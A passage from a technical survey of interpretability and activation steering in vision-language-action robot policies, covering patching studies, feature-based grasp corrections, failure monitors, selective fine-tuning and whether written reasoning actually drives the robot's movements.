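OpenVLA failed every rollout when Shi and colleagues blocked its action tokens from attending to the prompt. Its design makes this likely. The image patches come before the words and can't attend to them, so the model has to get the instruction from the text positions.

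Blocking attention creates activations that never occur in normal operation, and these may partly cause a failure. But hiding text from the expert on Goal did not hurt performance, so it is unlikely that every such edit simply breaks π0.5.

### Patching the action expert

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked at which layers of the action expert respond when the instruction changes. They used π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, with 10,000 time steps sampled from demonstrations of the Long tasks, and changed the instruction in five ways:

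- They replaced a noun or verb with a synonym.
- They replaced it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple".
- They reversed a direction, such as "left" to "right".
- They replaced an object name with something found in no LIBERO scene.
- They deleted the whole instruction.

For each change they ran the model on the clean and the corrupted instruction. Activation patching then repeats the corrupted run with one layer's activation replaced by the clean one, and measures how the error $M$ changes:

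$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M\big(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\big) - M\big(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big).$$

The error is the flow-matching loss for the demonstrated movement. Since exact patching requires a separate run for every layer, they mostly used attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a gradient:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) \approx \big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)\cdot \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}} M.$$

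Suppose the error depends on one number $a$ as $M = 4 - a^2$, with a corrupted value of 0.5 and a clean value of 2. Changing $a$ from the corrupted value to the clean one lowers the error from 3.75 to 0. The gradient at 0.5 is −1, so the estimated effect is $1.5 \times (-1) = -1.5$, less than half the true effect.

The approximation worked well for GR00T N1.7, where estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero, so the estimates are a poor guide to which of π0.5's layers process language.

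In GR00T N1.7, the effects were largest in about the first ten of 32 layers. They rose and fell in a regular pattern that matches the model's design, in which only every fourth layer attends to the words. In π0.5, the estimates suggest that the earliest layers, those around layer 6 and those after layer 12 are important. Exact patching on a subset of layers supports this for the early ones.

Both models reacted strongly when the instruction was empty or reversed a direction, and much less when it named an object that wasn't in the scene. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym. That is less surprising on the Long suite, where each scene identifies its task and the object's name adds little. The names still matter for some Long tasks, though. When Shi and colleagues replaced object names in seven Long instructions, success stayed between 60 and 100%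 for four and fell to 30% for the other three.

Wulff and Cangelosi also compared the overall arrangement of the activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the instruction hardly changed this arrangement but had some of the largest effects on the output. They suggest that "left" and "right" have similar representations, so a small internal change produces a large change in movement. A researcher who looked only for large changes in the activations would miss this effect.

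Wulff and Cangelosi left out the samples that a change didn't apply to, and only about four of the ten Long instructions contain a direction such as "left" or "bottom". The effects of changing directions and changing other words were therefore measured on different sets of tasks, and the large effect of changing directions could partly reflect the tasks that contain them.

The signs are also confusing. By the printed formula, a negative effect means that restoring the clean activation reduced the error, as it should if the layer carries useful information about the instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi instead treat negative effects in late layers as unusual, and suggest that later layers partly repair the damage from a corrupted instruction. Either their code uses the opposite sign or this explanation isn't needed. In π0.5, exact patching gave clearly negative effects for reversed directions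 in several layers, as expected from the printed formula.

Wulff and Cangelosi always measured error against the original demonstration, so they can show that the words influence the movement but not whether the model uses them correctly. If the demonstration puts a mug on the left plate and the changed instruction names the right plate, a model that follows the new instruction will have a large error, and so will a model whose movement is merely disrupted. They ran no complete rollouts with the changed instructions, so their experiments don't show which plate the robot would have put the mug on.

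## Internal features in robot operation and training

Most of the edits so far were experiments on a model, but a few groups have used internal features in practice to correct a robot that keeps making the same mistake, detect failing attempts, and reduce the resources needed to fine-tune or run a policy.

### Correcting a grasp with a sentence

Geek+, a Chinese maker of warehouse robots, announced a correction system called Gravity Control in October 2026. The fullest technical account is ITBear's *颠覆传统重训模式！极智嘉发布 Gravity Control因果干预模型，自然语言直接纠偏* (2026), which appears to reprint the company's announcement. In its main example, a policy can pick up bread and put it on a plate, but fails when the bread lies sideways. An operator gives a correction such as "grasp deeper and lower", and the system edits the policy's activations to lower the gripper. The correction doesn't change the policy's weights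 or require new demonstrations.

The features come from a TopK sparse autoencoder. The developers label them, amplify or suppress each one, and record how the commands for position, rotation and the gripper change. They keep a feature if it moves the robot in a consistent direction, if stronger edits have stronger effects, and if the effect is mostly confined to the intended part of the movement. A feature that lowers the gripper but also twists the wrist would fail the last test, which Geek+ measures with a "specificity ratio". The announcement gives no formula for this ratio. Features that pass go into a table. While the robot works, a separate vision-language model matches the operator's sentence to an entry in the table, and a gate caps the strength of the edit.

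Geek+ found that many features in the language layers had names that suggested motion but did not affect it. Only features in the action expert passed every test. Jin and colleagues likewise found much larger effects in the π0.5 action expert than in its backbone. This pattern can't fully describe OpenVLA-OFT, which Geek+ also tested, because that model has no separate action expert.

On a physical robot, success on unfamiliar set-ups rose from 17.5% to 87.5% overall, and from 5% to 95% for the sideways bread. The number of trials isn't given in the text of the announcement. The percentages would fit 40 trials per condition, 20 of them with the bread, but that is a guess. If it is right, luck can't explain the gain, since the 95% confidence interval for 19 successes in 20 trials starts at 76%, far above the original 5%.

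A bigger problem is that the only baseline is the unedited policy, so we don't know how a random edit of the same size, or a correction that doesn't touch the network, would have done. It is also unclear whether the operators adjusted the sentence or the strength on these same set-ups before the trials that counted.

A longer and openly promotional report, 新智元's *一块面包，就让全球机器人集体破防？* (2026), adds that the system can correct only skills the policy already has. It also calls a jump from 5% to 95% extremely rare among published corrections of this kind.

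### The same correction without access to the network

A jump nearly as large is possible without any internal edit. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, add a correction directly to the robot's commands:

$$a_t^{\text{corrected}} = a_t + \delta_t.$$

A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into an axis, a direction, a size and a time window. The added movement ramps up and back down within the window, and the policy does the rest of the task by itself. The same sentence applies to every later attempt at that task.

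They tested this with π0.5 on an xArm7 robot whose base they had moved. In each of two conditions with a familiar object, success rose from 10 of 30 trials to 30 of 30. With a new object, it rose from 2 of 30 to 24 of 30. The robot failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction. Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write.

Gravity Control most needs a baseline that changes the robot's commands directly. If the gripper closes too high, adding a downward movement to the command may work as well as finding a feature that lowers the gripper. A feature edit might adapt better to the scene because the later layers still process the current images. To show an advantage, Geek+ would have to run both methods on the same set-ups.

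Kwon and colleagues also sorted 133 failing instruction-model pairs by type of failure. The models were OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, tested on simulated tasks outside their fine-tuning data. In about half the pairs, the model misinterpreted the task, for example by treating "the middle bowl" as the one in the middle of the picture. In just under a quarter, it picked the wrong object. In another 22 to 23%, it reached the right target but moved the wrong distance or with the wrong force, and in the rest it stopped after the first stage. Corrections to the size of a movement, including "grasp deeper", can help only with the errors of distance or force. One person did all the labelling, so the exact shares are uncertain.

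Geek+ eventually wants software to notice a mistake, diagnose it and apply the correction without an operator. When Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to write corrections from the same videos, its corrections fixed none of the failures in up to ten attempts. Stronger models are now available, but the researchers doubt that a stronger model would be enough on its own. They cite tests in which GPT-6 Astra, controlling a robot directly, misjudged lift heights and timing even when it seemed to understand the task.

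### Detecting a failure from named features

Ahmed and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features to detect failures without changing the policy's activations. Their method, MIND, starts from a fixed list of concepts such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true almost every time the feature is active and the feature is active often enough when the concept is true. The name must also pass this test on separate attempts.

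At each step the monitor computes five numbers for every named feature. One indicates whether the feature is active now, three are averages of its activity over windows of different lengths, and one is how often it has recently switched on or off. A logistic model combines all these numbers $z_j$ into a failure score, $s = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j$. The alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for several frames in a row. Ahmed and colleagues set the threshold so that few successful training attempts would trigger the alarm.

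Because the score is a weighted sum, they can divide its rise above the successful average among the concepts:

$$s - \bar s = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j - \bar z_j).$$

Suppose the feature "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and its recent activity averages 0.6 in successful attempts. If its recent activity is now 0, it adds $-3 \times (0 - 0.6) = 1.8$ to the score. If "gripper closing next" has a weight of 1 and an activity of 0.7 instead of the usual 0.2, it adds 0.5. The missing grasp is the main reason for the alarm. A language model turns these contributions into a short note, such as that the policy was about to close the gripper but never represented the bowl as grasped.

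The main comparison is with a monitor that uses the full activation instead of named features. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one (0.5 is guessing). The figures in brackets are the share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm.

| Policy and tasks | Full activation | Named features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
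| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| LingBot-VLA, clicking a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

Named features detect failures about as accurately as the full activation. The LingBot-VLA scores are low partly because Ahmed and colleagues used only the opening frames, before many of the failures had happened.

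The alarm usually comes after a failure has begun. Ahmed and colleagues date the start of a failure to the moment when the robot drops the object for the last time, or when most successful attempts would already have reached a stage that this one never reaches, whichever is earlier. For π0.5 in simulation, the feature monitor caught 99% of failures, at a median of 10 steps after they began, and the full-activation monitor caught 95%, at a median of 25 steps. Across the tests, a simple timer that goes off when an attempt outlasts 95% of successful ones took 49 to 158 steps, compared with 10 to 28 for the named features. The monitor could therefore stop a failing robot much sooner than a timer, but it would rarely prevent the first mistake.

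On the physical robot, the results in the table are statistically compatible with guessing. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so few frames showed the failure. On the stove task, the best of several monitor designs fixed in advance caught 8 of 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stepped in, and raised one false alarm. On the cup-stacking task, it caught every failure on the second cup and none on the first.

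The explanatory notes are much less reliable than the alarms. They gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and for 3 of the 8 stove failures that could be checked. Ahmed and colleagues say the notes mostly match the record of active features, and they attribute the errors to the limited list of concepts. Software that used these notes to choose a correction would often choose the wrong one.

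### Fine-tuning only the attention heads that fit the task

Features can also guide training, as in the masking of demonstrations that made π0.5 slower to recover from a missed grasp. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) use activations to decide which weights to train. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which compute separate attention weights. The π0 and π0.5 backbones have 18 layers of 8 heads, or 144 heads in total.

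The researchers record 20 demonstrations of a new task and run them through the policy. For each head at each moment, they predict the robot's action by averaging the actions taken at the moments in other demonstrations when that head's activation was most similar. If the robot moved down 1.8 and 2.2 centimetres at the two most similar moments, the prediction is 2.0 centimetres. They keep the 20 heads whose predictions have the smallest average squared error relative to the real actions. Once the activations are stored, the selection takes about 12 seconds.

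They then train only those heads' query weights, which determine what each head attends to, and the associated feed-forward weights. They train the query weights with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard method that keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The baseline, "full-head LoRA", trains all heads. The table gives success rates in percent over 40 trials per task on a physical Franka arm.

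| Task | π0, all heads | π0, selected heads | π0.5, all heads | π0.5, selected heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marker in mug | 75 | 80 | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Press button hard | 45 | 75 | 90 | 85 |
| Pick up cube | 75 | 90 | 70 | 77.5 |
| Cube in bowl | 60 | 85 | 65 | 80 |
| Push cup to bowl | 10 | 17.5 | 20 | 27.5 |
| Average | 53 | 69.5 | 61.5 | 68.5 |

The improvement is well beyond chance for π0 but not for π0.5, even with all 200 π0.5 trials pooled. Mitra and colleagues write that their method matches or beats the baseline in every case, but on the button task π0.5 did slightly worse with the selected heads than with the baseline. Training time fell from 239 to 189 minutes for π0 and from 214 to 185 for π0.5.

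The number of trainable weights fell by 96%, from about 1.8 billion in the LoRA baseline to under 80 million. But 1.8 billion is more than half of the model and far more than low-rank adapters normally have, so the baseline must have trained most of the feed-forward weights in full. With only 20 demonstrations, a method that trains fewer weights might do better simply because it overfits less.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of heads matters. On the marker task, 20 heads chosen by adding noise to each head and measuring the damage gave 15% success, compared with 80% for the similarity method. A gradient-based search also reached 80% but took 93 minutes to pick the heads. Training the query weights alone gave 10%, so the result also depends on the feed-forward weights. The main experiments don't include the simplest control, 20 heads chosen at random.

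Mitra and colleagues also report greater robustness. When they added distracting objects, π0.5 with selected heads still succeeded more often than the baseline (40% against 30%), but both success rates fell by 32.5 percentage points. The result on a task outside the training data is better evidence of robustness. After training only on the marker task, the robot picked up a mug in 65% of trials with selected heads and 42.5% with the baseline.

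The finished policy runs without edits or added delay, so it is easier to adopt than live steering for someone who already plans to fine-tune.

### Removing connections that the action expert barely uses

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses an experiment on a policy's internals to make the policy faster. In MolmoBot, an open VLA, the action expert receives information from the backbone through 36 connections, one per layer. The researchers replaced the information in one connection at a time with information from a run with the target in a different place. Replacing it at layer 24 alone moved the planned path more than halfway to the other target. Most other layers had little effect.

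They then trained a version that keeps only the connections at layers 23 to 25. Across 3,000 simulated attempts, it succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the original. Computation per action chunk fell by a third, and so did the time, from 311 to 209 milliseconds on an H100 processor handling 64 inputs at once. Part of the reduction comes from stopping the backbone early, because nothing uses its last ten layers.

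This experiment has the control that Mitra and colleagues' main results lack. With the same amount of further training, a version that kept only layer 24 succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 17.8% for one that kept only layer 12. On a physical robot, π0.5 with connections at three layers instead of 18 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, against 64 for the original. Removing connections saved little computation in π0.5, because its backbone already computes the values that the expert attends to.

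### Better prompts and more demonstrations

Rewording the instruction is the easiest alternative to an internal edit, and it also works on a hosted model whose activations the customer can't access. Watts and Cui's phrasing rules helped π0.5 on familiar tasks. *VLA Grounder* (2026) automates more of this by using reinforcement learning to train a separate model to rewrite commands for a frozen π0 or OpenVLA. The only training signal is whether the robot completes the task, and success rises on tasks that involve identifying objects or handling several of them.

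Those problems are mostly about what the robot should do, so verbal instructions are a natural way to fix them. Feature edits and added movements are more useful for small adjustments that the training instructions never mentioned, such as closing the gripper two centimetres lower.

More demonstrations can teach a policy a skill it lacks, which correcting a single movement cannot do. But they may help only in situations close to the ones people recorded. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), fine-tuning on human corrections improved success by 40% when the robot started from the situations in the corrections, but it failed to generalise to different starting states. The paper's own method, which learns from corrections paired with a description of their meaning, made better use of fewer corrections.

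### Before an operator relies on live edits

An operator first needs a safe range for the strength of an edit. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that π0.5 responds gradually to stronger edits, and the same pattern appeared in π0 and π0-FAST. But this pattern describes the average output of a single prediction, and a full rollout can respond much more abruptly. Task success fell steeply when Jin and colleagues scaled features in π0.5. Babu and colleagues built controllers that adjust the strength during the rollout. Gravity Control has a cap, but the announcement doesn't give its value or any results without it. The robot's ordinary controller still has to limit the arm's speed and force.

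The direction of an edit also needs testing, because the arm may move opposite to what a feature's name suggests. When Ahmed and colleagues held named features at a high value in OpenVLA, the arm moved as the name predicted for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π0.5 the effect was reversed. Holding the feature for movement in the positive x direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while holding random features raised it to 48%.

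Side effects are hard to see in tests on tasks that usually fail. Kwon and colleagues write the gain from a correction as

$$\Delta = p\,\rho - (1-p)\,\beta,$$

where $p$ is the failure rate without it, $\rho$ is the share of those failures that it fixes, and $\beta$ is the share of successes that it ruins. On a simulated microwave task, the policy failed 9 times in 50. The correction fixed 5 of those failures but ruined 8 of the 41 successes, for a net loss of three. Had they counted only the fixed failures, as they did for their main simulation results, the correction would have looked helpful. With the sideways bread, $p$ was 95%, so even an edit that ruined every success would have cost only 5 percentage points. The Gravity Control figures therefore can't establish that the edit is harmless on bread in its usual position.

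Testing whether an edit causes failures takes many rollouts on tasks that already work. If an edit ruins none of 300 attempts that would otherwise succeed, the true failure rate it causes is probably below 1%. After only 30 such attempts, the rate could still be as high as 10%.

Delay is the requirement with the most measurements. Edits have been timed for COAST, DiMaS and the probe correction, and the longest delay was COAST's, at 31 milliseconds per call. By comparison, *ActionGround* (2026) reports less than 1 millisecond per step for a rule layer outside the network that corrects a policy's actions. A robot that takes 50 steps a second has 20 milliseconds for each, but a policy that predicts chunks can spread the delay over many steps. The Gravity Control announcement gives no delay figure, which would have to include the time its vision-language model takes to interpret the operator's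 sentence.

After a model update, an operator has to check the edits again, because fine-tuning can move or remove the features they depend on. Some features seem to survive. Khan and colleagues steered a robot policy with a dictionary trained on the original language model, and Makowski and colleagues found that a navigation model kept its neurons for direction words. Neither result shows that an edit of a given strength has the same effect before and after an update. If the developers also retrain the autoencoder, the feature numbers in a table like Gravity Control's no longer refer to the same features, and the new features need to be labelled and tested.

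## What steering shows about a model's reasoning

An operator can use an edit without knowing why it works. A researcher who wants to use the edit to explain how the policy chooses its actions needs more evidence, and how much more depends on the conclusion. The table lists five possible conclusions about a feature, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Test | What the test has to exclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
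| Readable: the activations contain the quantity | Probe them in new scenes, and compare with a probe on the policy's raw inputs | The probe has learned a coincidence or merely recovers an input |
| Influential: changing the feature changes what the robot does | Compare with random edits of the same size, from the same starting positions | Any disturbance this large would have the same effect |
| Specific: the edit changes this quantity and little else | Reverse the edit, measure other quantities, and run tasks that shouldn't need the feature | General damage, or a direction that mixes several quantities |
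| Used: the policy relies on the feature when nobody edits it | Remove the feature, or set it to values that occur in normal rollouts | The edit works through a route that is normally inactive |
| Part of reasoning: the feature is a step in working out the action | Change one intermediate result and check that later results and the action change to match, including in situations absent from training | A learned association between a situation and a movement |

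Evidence for one claim doesn't automatically support the weaker ones. Random noise can influence a robot without representing anything.

Testing in new scenes matters because a feature can work well on the data in which researchers found it and badly elsewhere. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched a language model for features that indicate whether the model has enough information to answer a question. On the dataset used for the search, the best single features were right about 80% of the time and a linear probe about 90%. Results varied widely on other kinds of questions. The features did badly on yes/no questions, and the probe did badly on questions about celebrities. The autoencoder for an earlier layer contained good features for some of these datasets, but the search had picked different ones. In a robotics version of this test, researchers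 would find a "grasp" feature in scenes with mugs and then try it on drawer handles.

Random edits used as controls should match the real edit in layer and size. Reversing an edit takes little extra work and tests whether its effect is specific. The height correction by Buurmeijer and colleagues passed this test. Trying an edit on unrelated tasks also tests specificity, and Jin and colleagues' removal of event features from OpenVLA failed that test.

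To test whether the policy uses a feature, a researcher should keep the edit within the feature's natural range. If a neuron's activation lies between 0 and 2 in recorded rollouts, setting it to 2 gives it a value the policy might produce by itself. Setting it to 10 tests how the network responds to a value it has never received.

A modest, testable definition of reasoning is that the policy computes an intermediate result and uses it to compute something else that determines the action. Suppose a robot opens a drawer before putting a bowl inside. The policy may have represented the drawer as closed and inferred that it must open it, or it may have learned to pull the handle whenever a scene looks like this one. If a researcher changes "closed" to "open" inside the network, a policy that reasons should go straight to the bowl. The same should happen with a cupboard, if the policy learned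 about cupboards and drawers separately in training.

### Dormant pathways and backup components

An edit can change behaviour through a pathway that the policy doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the arm moves slowly and −1 when it moves fast, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 in normal rollouts, but later layers shorten the arm's step by one centimetre for each unit added to it. An edit that raises the second number would therefore slow the arm, even though the policy normally controls its speed elsewhere in the network.

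Now take the direction $v = (0.71, 0.71)$, which has length 1. Its dot product with the activation is 0.71 for slow movement and −0.71 for fast movement, so $v$ works perfectly as a probe. To steer, a researcher gives a fast activation the reading of a slow one:

$$(-1, 0) + 1.41\,v = (0, 1).$$

The arm's step becomes one centimetre shorter, as intended. The probe's reading stays within its natural range, but the activation's second number is now 1, which never happens in normal operation. Removing the direction $v$ is also misleading. It changes the slow activation from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, -0.5)$, which makes the step half a centimetre longer and suggests that the policy was using $v$ to move slowly.

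A researcher can expose this by splitting $v$ into $(1, 0)$, along which recorded activations vary, and $(0, 1)$, along which they don't, and editing with each part separately. Here the first edit does nothing and the second has the whole effect. The full activation, not just the probe's reading, has to resemble one that the policy produces by itself.

Backup components cause the opposite mistake, which is to dismiss a component that matters. Suppose component A normally sends a signal of 1 that slows the arm, and component B adds whatever is missing from that signal. While A works, B contributes nothing, unlike in ordinary redundancy, where several components are active at once. If a researcher removes A, B supplies the full signal and the arm moves as before, so A seems irrelevant. Removing A while holding B at its normal 0 would reveal A's role.

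A robot policy can also use new camera images to correct for an edit. If the edit makes one movement a centimetre too short, the next image shows the gripper a centimetre further from the cup, and the policy can make up the distance. A null result over a whole rollout is therefore weak evidence that the policy doesn't use a feature. Comparing the policy's actions with and without the edit for the same image avoids this problem.

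### What the evidence on the "slow" neurons supports

Häon and colleagues chose their "slow" neurons by the words that the neurons' weights promote. They did not test whether these neurons are more active when the arm moves slowly, so even the weakest claim, that their activity indicates speed, lacks direct evidence. This test would need only recorded data, since their demonstrations include slow, medium and fast episodes.

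There is better evidence that the neurons influence the model's actions. On the UR5 robot arm, the edit made the commanded movements smaller, while raising the activations of random neurons made little difference. However, the random neurons were a weak control, and the robot did not execute the edited commands.

It remains unclear how specific the edits' effects are, because the test measured only speed and the "fast" edit did not produce the opposite effect. Häon and colleagues also warn that a value vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks, so a vector for "up" in one setting may behave differently in another.

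*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* includes a side experiment on OpenVLA that could help test whether an edit works through the direction a neuron is named for. A neuron's activation in these models is a product, $f_i = \mathrm{GELU}(a_i)\, b_i$, where both $a_i$ and $b_i$ depend on the input and GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. The usual edit overrides the whole product. The side experiment fixed only $a_i$ and reportedly worked about as well. But $b_i$ can be negative. If $a_i = 10$ and $b_i = -0.3$, the activation is −3, and the neuron subtracts its "slow" vector instead of adding it. If the edit still slows the arm in such cases, the named direction can't be the reason. Recording the sign of $b_i$ during those runs would show whether this happens.

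The experiments also do not show that the policy uses these neurons to move slowly, because they only increase the neurons' activations. One test would be to find situations in which the unedited policy slows down, set the neurons to zero there, and see whether the arm speeds up. The existing evidence supports only the claim that these neurons influence the commands.

### "Compositional reasoning across layers"

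Häon and colleagues conclude that VLAs learn concepts in pretraining in a way that supports "compositional reasoning across layers". They argue that word meanings survive robot training alongside action tokens in every layer, and that this training rewires less than 25% of the neurons to predict actions. They add that the "slow" edit works even though training gave no feedback on what the action tokens mean.

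This is reasonable evidence that some link between the concept and the movement survived. But a fixed association between "slow" and small steps in the output vectors would explain the result without any intermediate inference.

The experiments activate one concept at a time, so they don't test whether the policy can combine concepts in new ways, as the word "compositional" suggests. A better test would use demonstrations in which the robot carries objects either slowly and high or quickly and low, then increase the activation of the "slow" and "low" neurons together to see whether the robot produces a slow, low carry, which would be new behaviour. Li's blended instructions on π0 came closer because the robot completed new combinations of familiar tasks, but a person chose which tasks to combine and when to switch.

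"Across layers" suggests that later layers build on results from earlier ones. However, the early "up" edits in OpenVLA had almost no effect, and the UR5 edits were mostly in the last four layers, which leaves few later layers to build on them. A direct test would be to increase the activations for a concept in an early layer while holding selected later activations at their normal values. If the effect disappeared, it would depend on those later activations.

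### Language-model tools that still produce numbers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that the standard interpretability tools depend on seven convenient properties of text transformers. It labels the corresponding cautions A1 to A7, sorts VLAs into seven architecture types, and identifies which cautions apply to each type. Depending on its design, a VLA lacks between two and six of these properties. The abstract lists five of them, and the table pairs each of those five with a VLA that lacks it.

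| Convenience in a language model | Example of a VLA that lacks it |
| --- | --- |
| One residual stream | π0 has separate streams for its backbone and its action expert |
| One matrix that turns activations into word scores | The π0.5 action expert outputs decimal numbers |
| Layers that all work alike | In GR00T N1.7, only every fourth layer of the action module attends to the words |
| One pass through the network per output | π0 refines each action chunk over ten steps |
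| A target token that a researcher can check | Many different movements of a π0 arm would complete the same grasp |

Each missing convenience affects different tools. Without a target token, for example, a researcher has to measure the damage from an edit with a substitute, such as the distance from one demonstrated movement. An edited policy that successfully grasps the mug from the other side then scores poorly. The Guide separates tools that remain safe on a given architecture from those that need a small adaptation and those that need re-engineering.

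The logit lens can fail without warning. It takes a language model's output matrix, which the model normally applies only after the last layer, and applies it at every layer to show which words score highest there. Even for language models, *PatchLens* (2026) treats this as an approximation, because later layers may overwrite the leading word, and information that the model relies on may never rank high. The lens is exact at the last layer, where it repeats the model's own output step.

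Now apply the lens to the backbone of π0.5. The activations have the right number of coordinates for the backbone's output matrix, so the software runs normally. Suppose that at the last layer "left" scores 3 and "right" scores 1. Considering only these two words, the lens gives "left" a probability of

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^1} = 0.88.$$

Swapping the two scores would not change the arm's movement, even though they look like a strong preference for going left, because π0.5 discards the output of the last backbone layer when it generates a movement. The lens is therefore meaningless at that layer, the one where it would be exact in a language model. The action expert does receive information from earlier backbone layers, but through attention matrices that may respond to quite different directions from the ones that determine the word scores.

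The gradient shortcut that Wulff and Cangelosi used for activation patching also produced numbers for π0.5 that were almost unrelated to the exact effects.

### Policies that write a plan before acting

Before each action, some VLAs write a few sentences, such as "The stove is on the table. Turn the knob on the stove." Developers often say this text lets people see what the robot is about to do and correct it.

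In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. They point out that text and action can match perfectly even if the action comes from a pathway that bypasses the text, so testing faithfulness requires changing the text. If the reasoning is faithful, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" should make the car turn right.

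Under their strictest definition, the image may affect the action only through the text. That is too demanding for a robot arm, because a short sentence can't specify the position of a mug's handle to the millimetre. A more reasonable definition would require the text to determine which object the robot reaches for and what it does with it, and let the image guide the movement.

The most direct test on a robot arm uses DeepThinkVLA, a policy with 2.9 billion parameters that writes new reasoning text before each chunk of ten actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) replaced the object names in its instruction, in its written reasoning, or in both, so that "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 rollouts per condition on the LIBERO Goal suite.

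| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3 |
| Correct | The policy's own, with object names replaced | 76.5 |
| Object names replaced | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5 |
| Object names replaced | Text the policy wrote from the correct instruction | 59.3 |

In the last condition, the correct instruction could affect the movement only through the written text. Success was 47.8 points higher than with the text based on the wrong instruction, and it rose on all ten tasks, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. This is strong evidence that a goal expressed in the text can affect the robot's movements.

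The text doesn't fully control them, though. Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38.0 points. Part of the gain may also come from removing misleading text. The wrong instruction still contains "turn on", for example, a useful clue to the task. Trinh and colleagues suggest pairing the wrong instruction with empty text to measure this.

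The second condition is more informative about normal operation because the instruction is correct. Wrong object names in the text lowered performance by 20.8 points. In an earlier run on all four suites, performance fell by 19.3 points on Goal but only 3.2 to 6.2 on the others, where the scene gives more information about the task.

### The same policy with nonsense text

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) got a very different result from DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the appearance of scenes from all four suites. They ran the same 100 episodes with different text but kept the instruction correct.

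| Written reasoning | Success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| The policy's own | 86 |
| Corrected | 89 |
| Object names changed | 87 |
| Actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91 |
| Gibberish | 90 |
| None | 91 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The text did affect the movements, since the gripper commands differed from the original in about a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks. But reversing the stated action changed them no more than gibberish did.

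The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. The loss that Trinh and colleagues measured from wrong object names averages about 8 points over the four suites. Karnik and colleagues' confidence interval for changed object names extends only to a loss of 5 points, so the studies must also differ in some other way, perhaps in the severity of the edits.

Karnik and colleagues also compared the text with the gripper's motion. When the text mentioned grasping or releasing, the gripper moved as described in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and hardly moved in the rest. The 9.0% probably understates how well the text describes the behaviour, because a gripper that already holds an object can't close much further, but this less easily explains the movements in the opposite direction.

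*DeepThinkVLA* (2025) describes an attempt to tie a policy's text to its actions. It reports that text learned by imitation alone gave no protection when the conditions for carrying out the robot's actions changed. Success fell by 32.0 points, against 31.6 for a policy that wrote no text. The developers therefore added reinforcement learning that rewarded text and actions together when the robot completed its task. This reward reinforces any combination that succeeds, so it can't prevent the policy from ignoring its text when the image and instruction are enough.

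Other policies depend much more on their text. Trinh and colleagues cite the TRAP experiment, in which GraspVLA received reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instructed task. They also cite an early text-writing policy whose success rate on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% after a person corrected the text.

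Reasoning text can also help regardless of its content, because it gives the network extra positions in which to compute. *R³* (2026) varies how much a vision-language model reasons while it directs a frozen low-level policy, and finds that reasoning at run time generalises better than using it only during training. This shows that producing the reasoning helps, but varying its length doesn't separate the effect of its content from that of the extra computation. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) describes a useful control, which replaces the text with a similar number of meaningless tokens.

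Even a correct plan may not lead to the right movement. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0 whose plans were always correct on familiar tasks, and most of its failures came from its actions. They had the policy propose several action sequences, simulated each one, and used a separate model to choose the sequence that best matched the plan. This check from outside the policy made the robot follow its plan more closely and improved success by 8% on familiar tasks.

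### Written explanations in self-driving models

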